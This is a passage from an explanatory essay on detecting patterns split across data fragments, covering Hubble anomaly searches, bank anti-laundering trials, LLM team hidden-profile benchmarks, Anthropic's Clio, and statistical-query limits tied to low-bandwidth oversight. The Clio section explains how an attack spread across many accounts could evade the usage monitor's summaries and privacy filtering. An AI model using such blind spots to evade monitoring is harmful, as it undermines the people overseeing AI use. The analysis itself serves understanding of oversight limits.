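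Volunteers discussed the star on the forum and alerted professional astronomers, including Tabetha Boyajian. Later observations showed that the dips were deeper in blue light than in red, which points to fine dust and rules out a solid object as the cause. As with the Voorwerp, the discovery depended on volunteers being able to comment on something outside their assigned task.

### An AI search of the Hubble archive

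Volunteers cannot keep up with the largest archives. O'Ryan and Gómez (2025), in *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, used a neural network to search the Hubble Space Telescope archive. Each cutout was a greyscale picture 150 pixels wide, centred on one object in an existing catalogue.

The search started with only three examples, all edge-on discs of dust around young stars. The network, AnomalyMatch, also learned from unlabelled cutouts. When it classified a slightly altered version of a picture with high confidence, it used that classification as the label for training on a heavily altered version of the same picture. After each round of training, it ranked the cutouts, and a person looked at the highest-ranked ones and labelled more examples. The search soon widened to include merging galaxies and other oddities. The final training set had 375 anomalies,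 1,025 ordinary pictures and about 99,000 unlabelled ones.

The network scored all 99.6 million cutouts in two and a half days. O'Ryan and Gómez took the 5,000 highest-scoring cutouts and removed duplicates, leaving 1,339 distinct objects. O'Ryan examined each one and judged 163 to be ordinary. ESA/Hubble's *Researchers discover hundreds of cosmic anomalies with help from AI* (2026), which announced the results in January, reports more than 1,300 true anomalies, but the paper's count is 1,176. About half were merging galaxies, and 43 did not fit any known category. The scientific literature did not mention 810 of the 1,339 objects.

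This rate is far better than that of the searches for missing planes, but it applies only to the top of the list. People inspected about one cutout in 20,000, so nobody knows how many anomalies ranked lower. Some probably ranked lower because of how the pictures were cut. Large galaxies filled the whole cutout and showed little detail, and the network gave them low scores.

The person who chose the training examples also influenced which images the network scored as anomalies. The network could still detect kinds of anomaly missing from those examples. Before it was given any labelled examples of quasars that gravity had split into several images, it already gave such quasars high scores. But it could only rank images, so people still had to decide which of the unusual ones were worth studying.

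### Unusual compared with what

O'Ryan and Gómez define an anomaly as an outlier from the general population, so a worker has to know what most of the images look like to recognise one. A worker can recognise a boat from a description without knowing what the other tiles contain. Merging galaxies stand out in the Hubble archive but would be ordinary in a catalogue of mergers. A worker whose first galaxy is a merger can't tell that most galaxies look different.

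One solution is experience. If a worker looks at n items chosen at random and none is of a certain kind, the worker can be about 95% confident that this kind makes up less than

3 / n

of the collection. To establish that something occurs less than once in 4,000 items, roughly the frequency of the Green Peas, one person would need to see about 12,000 items without finding any. A forum can pool the experience of thousands of people who have each seen far fewer.

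Another solution is to give each worker a summary of the rest. Every worker first measures some feature of their own item, such as its colour, and sends the number to a combiner. The combiner works out the average and the standard deviation, which measures how much the items usually vary, and sends both back. Each worker can then calculate

z = (own measurement − average) / standard deviation

and report the item if z is far from zero. If both numbers have three digits, there are only a million possible messages, well within the 10^8 inputs that Christiano considered safe.

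The alert systems of modern sky surveys make a similar comparison. Software for the Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey telescope in California, subtracts an older reference image from each new one, leaving only things that have moved or changed in brightness. Each alert contains small image cutouts and a record of recent measurements at the same position. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile uses the same method on a larger scale, and its designers planned for up to about ten million alerts a night. Programs called brokers compare the alerts with catalogues of known objects, so they can check each small fragment against years of earlier observations. They then forward the alerts that match an astronomer's interests.

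A summary is useful only for features that someone thought to measure. A table of galaxies' colours, sizes and shapes would not have included the cloud beside van Arkel's spiral. It would also describe each object separately, so it would leave out any pattern that exists only in the links between records.

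## Finding money laundering and other patterns spread over many records

A pattern in the links between records can disappear when workers hold different parts of a dataset, depending on how the data is divided. Most datasets are tables, with one row for each record and one column for each kind of fact. Two banks hold different rows if each has full details of its own customers. A bank and a tax office hold different columns if the bank records what people spend and the tax office records what they earn.

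### Splitting a table by rows

Many ordinary statistics can still be computed exactly when the data is split by rows. Suppose two workers each hold the records of two bank customers. For each customer, x is the number of years they have had an account and y is the number of transfers they made last week. The first worker has the records (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the second has (3, 4) and (4, 3). Each worker sends the combiner five numbers.

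| | Records | Sum of x | Sum of y | Sum of x² | Sum of xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Second worker | 2 | 7 | 7 | 25 | 24 |
| Total | 4 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 28 |

From the totals, the combiner can work out that the mean of x is 10/4 = 2.5 and its variance is 30/4 − 2.5² = 1.25. It can also fit a regression line, whose slope is the expected change in y for each extra year:

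slope = (4 × 28 − 10 × 10) / (4 × 30 − 10²) = 0.6

Someone with all four records would get exactly the same answers. The workers would still need to send only five numbers even if each had a million records.

The workers have to send totals rather than conclusions. In each worker's two records, the customer with the older account made one fewer transfer, so both workers would report a slope of −1, and a vote between them would give the wrong answer.

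Learning methods that rely on sums of this kind can run on many computers at once, each with its own rows. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) notes that the speedup is almost proportional to the number of computers.

A median is harder to rebuild. If one worker holds 1, 2 and 9 and another holds 3, 4 and 5, their medians are 2 and 4, and the median of all six numbers is 3.5. If the first holds 1, 2 and 3 and the second holds 3, 4 and 9, their medians are still 2 and 4, but the overall median is 3. The combiner can still find the overall median by repeatedly guessing a value, asking each worker how many of their numbers are smaller, adding up the counts and adjusting the guess.

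### Splitting a table by columns

Now suppose one worker holds all four values of x and another holds all four values of y. Neither can calculate the sum of xy, because that requires knowing which x belongs to which y. The slope is 0.6 for the customers above, but it would be 1 if the same values of y were in increasing order and −1 if they were in decreasing order. Each worker's totals would be the same in all three cases.

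A link between columns can vanish. Suppose A and B are two fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and the label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| A | B | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A worker who sees only A and the label finds that each label appears on half of the records with A = 1 and half of those with A = 0, so this worker can predict the label only 50% of the time. The same is true of a worker who sees only B, but someone who sees both columns is right 100% of the time. Adding up the two workers' reports doesn't help, for the same reason that a vote among small windows cannot decide whether a figure is connected.

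The workers can find the rule by matching up a few records. If the labels were random, the exclusive-or rule would fit 20 matched records only about one time in a million. But somebody has to think of comparing those two columns, and a table with 1,000 columns has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three.

### A loop of payments through three banks

Payments between banks create a similar problem. Suppose Dana, at one bank, sends £5,000 to Emil at a second bank. Emil sends it on to Farah at a third, and Farah sends it back to Dana. Each bank sees one ordinary payment in and one out. These would look much the same if Dana's money had come from an employer and Farah had spent hers on furniture.

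The banks could find the loop by passing labels, the same method workers can use to decide whether a figure is connected. Dana's bank attaches a random code to her payment, and each bank copies the code onto the next payment. If the code comes back, Dana's bank knows that the money has gone in a circle. But if every recipient makes ten payments, the code reaches about 1,000 accounts in three steps, nearly all of them innocent. Families and businesses also send money in circles, so a loop is only a reason to look more closely.

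Launderers also partly decide which fragment of the data each bank sees, because they choose which banks to use. They have a strong incentive to make each fragment look ordinary.

### Project Aurora

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, has tested how much banks could gain by sharing data. Its research arm, the BIS Innovation Hub, began with *Project Aurora* (2023), which used artificial payments because real ones are private and most real laundering goes undetected. According to the Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*, the data covered more than 155,000 accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries.

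The designers planted two kinds of laundering. In a layering scheme, money from one account spreads through several layers of other accounts and comes together again at the end. At each step, the people who pass it on keep a little as payment. In smurfing, launderers split cash into deposits small enough that the bank doesn't have to report them.

The designers then compared detectors given one institution's payments, one country's, or all six countries'. Fixed rules like those banks commonly use found at most 25% of the launderers when each institution worked alone. Machine-learning models given the same data found more than twice as many. A graph neural network, which learns from the pattern of links between accounts, did best, finding about 80% when given payments from all six countries.

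Better models with no extra data therefore account for a large part of the rise from 25% to 80%, and sharing data accounts for the rest. Similarly, most of the trained models cut false alarms by about 40% with no sharing and by about 75% with a national view, compared with rules at single institutions.

Banks cannot simply hand over their customers' payments, so the designers also tested ways of protecting the data. They first tried to encrypt everything in a form that allows calculation without decryption, but the encrypted data was too large to process. Instead, they encrypted the details that identify people and added random noise to the payments. They also tried federated learning, in which institutions train a shared model by exchanging updates to it without sharing the payments. The table shows the best model under each arrangement.

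| What institutions shared | Launderers found | Cut in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Protected payments within each country | about 60% | close to 80% |
| Protected payments across all countries | about 75% | 80% |
| Protected payments within each country, model updates between countries | about 70% | over 75% |
| Model updates only | slightly under 70% | 40% |

Model updates still work when the data is split by rows because the combiner can average them, much like the totals in the regression. They help each bank recognise suspicious behaviour, including behaviour that other banks have seen, but they don't show where a particular payment went next. Institutions that shared only updates found many individual launderers but could miss the links between them, so an investigator would have a list of suspicious accounts without knowing how the scheme connected them.

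### Project Hertha

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* (2025), a collaboration with the Bank of England, examined whether a payment system's operator could provide the view across banks that each bank lacks. The operator sees payments between all the banks in its network but knows little about the people who make them.

The artificial data was much larger this time, with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions over a year. It contained 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, which involved 1% of the accounts. Each bank saw everything about its own customers, including cash and other payments outside the system. The operator saw only the time, amount and purpose of each payment, with codes in place of names. Every detector flagged the 1% of accounts it considered riskiest. The designers trained the detectors on seven types of scheme and held back the other three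 to test how well the detectors found unfamiliar types.

| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Operator alone | Banks using the operator's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The operator found fewer illicit accounts than the banks did, although it could see the whole network. Knowing a customer well helped slightly more than seeing where the money went. Using both kinds of information was better than using either alone, but only by five percentage points. The gain was greatest for schemes that spread money among many accounts at different banks. The operator did much worse on schemes that used few accounts and mixed cash with other payment methods.

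The results also depended on how the banks combined the information. The BIS Innovation Hub found that banks did worse if they replaced their own risk scores with the operator's. Taking the higher of the two scores was better, but the best method was to feed the operator's score into the bank's own model, which could learn when that score was reliable.

If 1% of the tested accounts were illicit, as in the training data, about half of the flagged accounts were innocent even when the banks used the operator's scores. The operator was far more reliable when it flagged fewer accounts. Only 5% of the 500 accounts it scored as riskiest were false alarms, but when it tried to catch 51% of illicit accounts, 73% of its flags were wrong.

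Searching for whatever looks unusual worked well in the Hubble archive but failed here. Models given no examples of past crimes found only 6% of the illicit accounts, and more than nine in ten of their flags were false alarms, because honest people also do many unusual things with their money.

The results of both projects depend on the designers' assumptions about how criminals behave. Hertha's designers gave each type of scheme its own warning signs, such as round amounts, new accounts or large cash withdrawals, and a bank can see most of these on its own. If those signs had been weaker, the banks would have found less on their own, and seeing the whole network would have helped more. A model may also learn patterns left by the program that planted the schemes, as BagNet did with artificial outlines.

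Real data is messier in other ways. Aurora assumed that every institution recorded the same details with nothing missing, and that launderers' habits stayed the same, but real launderers would change their methods once they learned what the operator was looking for. Hertha left out business accounts and simulated the payment system of only one country. The BIS has called for long trials with real payments alongside existing systems. These would show how many alerts lead to confirmed cases, but could not easily show how much laundering both systems miss.

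### Facts that a group has to talk about

In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus began testing whether people who hold different facts put them together when they talk. They used what psychologists now call a hidden profile. Everyone in the group knows some facts that favour a wrong option. Each member also knows facts that nobody else has, and the right option becomes clear only when the group combines these.

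*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four people choose where to evacuate. All of them know that West City has well-supplied hotels, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One person also knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a huge fire is blocking the truck. North Hill, which still has a driveway, is the right choice. No private fact rules out a destination by itself, since the height of the river, for example, matters only to someone who also knows about the dam.

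A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 25 years of these experiments. As Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Consilience*, groups talked about shared facts far more than private ones, and were much less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had all the facts.

Some of this bias would occur even if people had no preference for familiar facts. Suppose each of four people mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3. The chance that somebody mentions a shared fact is

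1 − 0.7^4 = 76%

but a private fact has only one person to mention it, so its chance is 30%. The chance that all four private facts come up is 0.3^4, or less than 1%. Repetition can then make matters worse, because people who hear their own facts from others become more confident in the wrong answer.

### Teams of language models

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for teams of language models. The models were not told that their teammates had different facts. Across 15 models, teams were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single model given all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. Li and colleagues also tested people on three of the tasks.

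| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Scores before discussion were low partly because Li and colleagues generated most of the tasks automatically and kept only those that GPT-4.1 usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only some. The scores after discussion are more informative. Longer conversations did not close the gap, and larger teams did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in teams of three but by less than one point in teams of seven.

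The models could use the facts once they had them. On 18 tasks, Li and colleagues made every member reveal everything in its first message, and GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. It rose to 80% under a milder rule, in which each member shared one or two important facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the evidence before voting. So the groups failed mainly because members agreed too early and did not share useful facts.

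Newer models have the same weakness. Babu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored 7.7% on HiddenBench before discussion, 43.1% after members spoke in turn, and 95.4% when given all the facts. They then added a controller that chose who should speak next and what to ask for, such as a new fact or a challenge to the leading answer. With a version of the controller that followed simple rules, the team scored 100%.

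Across 12 models, the same controller averaged 83%, compared with 26% for speaking in turn, and it often beat a single model with all the facts. The comparison with the single model favours the team, because the controller could try several possible next messages before choosing one, while the single model answered directly. The scores for managed discussion also appear to be fractions of 45 trials, but HiddenBench has 65 tasks, so the methods may not have been tested on the same tasks.

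In HiddenBench, everything a team member knows fits in a few sentences. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used real contracts, company filings, medical papers and computer code, and identified the smallest set of facts needed for each decision. Across eight models, dividing those facts among a team lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points compared with giving them all to one model. When members first had to find the facts in their own documents, the success rate fell by another 19.9 points. A worker may fail to report a fact because nothing in its fragment shows that the fact is important.

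Asking the workers questions only partly solves this. In some teams, a coordinator chose whom to ask and what to ask them. It often asked a narrow question, and a member who held several necessary facts answered only that question. Messages from members with nothing useful to add could also do harm. In one set of tax problems, some members' documents contained none of the necessary facts. Removing those members' messages, without changing anyone else's, raised success from 21.2% to 68.9%.

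Short message limits also lowered the success rate. On two sets of legal problems, GPT-5.5 succeeded 55.3% of the time when members could use 32 tokens (words or parts of words) per message and 78.6% with 128 tokens, or roughly 100 English words. Raising the limit to 256 tokens brought no further gain. Saunders converted the unsafe limit for a low-bandwidth overseer to 38 words.

Training can make models share more. Park and colleagues rewarded a small model only for the quality of the team's final decision. On one set of financial questions, its score rose from 21.9% to 41.1%, and team members spoke more often.

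### Dividing a calculation among a hundred agents

A team can also fail after its members have shared their data. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided lists of numbers and other data among 2 to 100 agents. Some tasks, such as finding the largest number, need only one short report from each agent. Others, such as sorting a list or deciding whether a network is connected, can require every agent to learn from every other. The table gives success rates for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025. The amount of data grew with the number of agents, so a single agent also did worse in the lower rows.

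| Agents | Short reports: one agent with everything | Short reports: team | All-to-all: one agent with everything | All-to-all: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

One of the easier tasks was to calculate the bitwise exclusive-or of a long list of numbers. This work can be split by rows, because each agent can reduce its part to one number and a combiner can then reduce those numbers in the same way. In one run with 100 agents, however, the team gave 12 different answers. Agents often answered before they had heard from everyone. In another task, one agent submitted 208 instead of the correct 114 after contacting only 28 of the 100 agents.

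These failures come from letting the agents organise themselves. A few lines of code could collect the 100 numbers and combine them correctly every time. When people know in advance which calculation they want, they can program the combining step and use the models only to read the fragments.

### Summaries written before anyone knows the pattern

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a fixed procedure of this kind to study millions of conversations without having people read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A model reads one conversation at a time and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted help with. Another program turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers have similar numbers, and groups similar lists into clusters. A model then reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title for it.

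Clio can reveal patterns that are invisible in any single conversation. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam designed to rank highly in search engines, and then banned them. A single request for such text might look harmless, but many similar requests formed a cluster that stood out.

The method also costs only about $49 per 100,000 conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio sorted 94% into the right broad topic, compared with 5% for guessing. But the summaries were meant to record topic, so the test doesn't measure what they left out.

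A summary keeps the information relevant to the question it answers and drops most of the rest. Suppose 30 accounts are preparing an attack on the same small company. One asks for help with a polite email, another with a faulty script, and a third with a list of job titles. The company's name connects them, but under Clio's instructions the model must omit private information, including anything that identifies a small business, so the summaries would land in different clusters. The spam network was easier to find because its members were all doing the same thing.

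Clio also discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations to protect privacy. This would hide a small group even if its members' summaries matched.

An analyst who already suspects such an attack could run Clio again and ask which companies people mention, if the original conversations still exist and the privacy rules allow it. But it is hard to know what to ask, because no combiner can distinguish two collections of conversations that produce the same summaries.

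### What averages of single records cannot teach

Computer scientists have a precise version of this limit. In their model, a combiner may ask any question about a single record, such as whether its first bit matches its label, but receives only the average answer over all the data. They call such a question a statistical query. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) defines it for any question φ whose answers lie between 0 and 1. The combiner receives a value v that satisfies

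|v − average of φ| ≤ τ

where τ is the tolerance, or the largest error allowed. Means, variances and regressions all fit this model, because they depend on averages of single records.

Parity does not fit. Suppose every record contains n random bits, and a hidden rule selects some of them. The label is 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. With two selected bits, the label is their exclusive-or.

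There are 2^n possible rules, and any two of them give the same label on exactly half of all possible records. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* explains that this lack of correlation is what defeats statistical queries. For any one question, at most

1 / (4τ²)

of the rules can move the average by more than τ from what it would be with random labels. If the hidden rule is any other, the combiner may receive the same answer as if the labels were coin flips. With a tolerance of 1%, each question can test at most 2,500 rules. For n = 100 there are about 10^30 rules, so in the worst case the combiner would need more than 10^26 questions.

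Someone who can compare whole records needs only slightly more than 100 of them to find the hidden rule. If a record's only 1s are in positions 3 and 8 and its label is 1, the rule must select exactly one of those two positions. Each record gives one such equation, and a computer can quickly solve them together. The workers could therefore succeed by sending their records instead of answering questions about them.

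A related limit applies to one worker who reads the records in order and can remember only a little. Steinhardt, Valiant and Wager proved in 2016 that anything a combiner can learn from a modest number of statistical queries, a worker with a small memory can also learn from a reasonable number of records. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* gives the memory required as roughly

log(number of possible rules) × log(number of queries)

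They suspected that parity could not be learned this way. Ran Raz confirmed it in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (2016), proving that a worker needs either about n²/25 bits of memory or exponentially many records. For n = 1,000, the memory needed is about 40,000 bits. Christiano's unsafe limit is about 100 bits, so a chain of low-bandwidth overseers passing along one small note could not learn such a rule in any reasonable time.

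A worker with little memory can find a hidden rule if it knows which part of each record matters. *Towards a combinatorial characterization of bounded memory learning* (2020) considers records of n bits in which the hidden rule uses only the first √n. If each record has 10,000 bits, the worker can ignore all but the first 100 and store the equations it needs in about 10,000 bits, the length of one record. A combiner limited to statistical queries would still have to choose among 2^100 possible rules, even if it knew which 100 bits to ask about.
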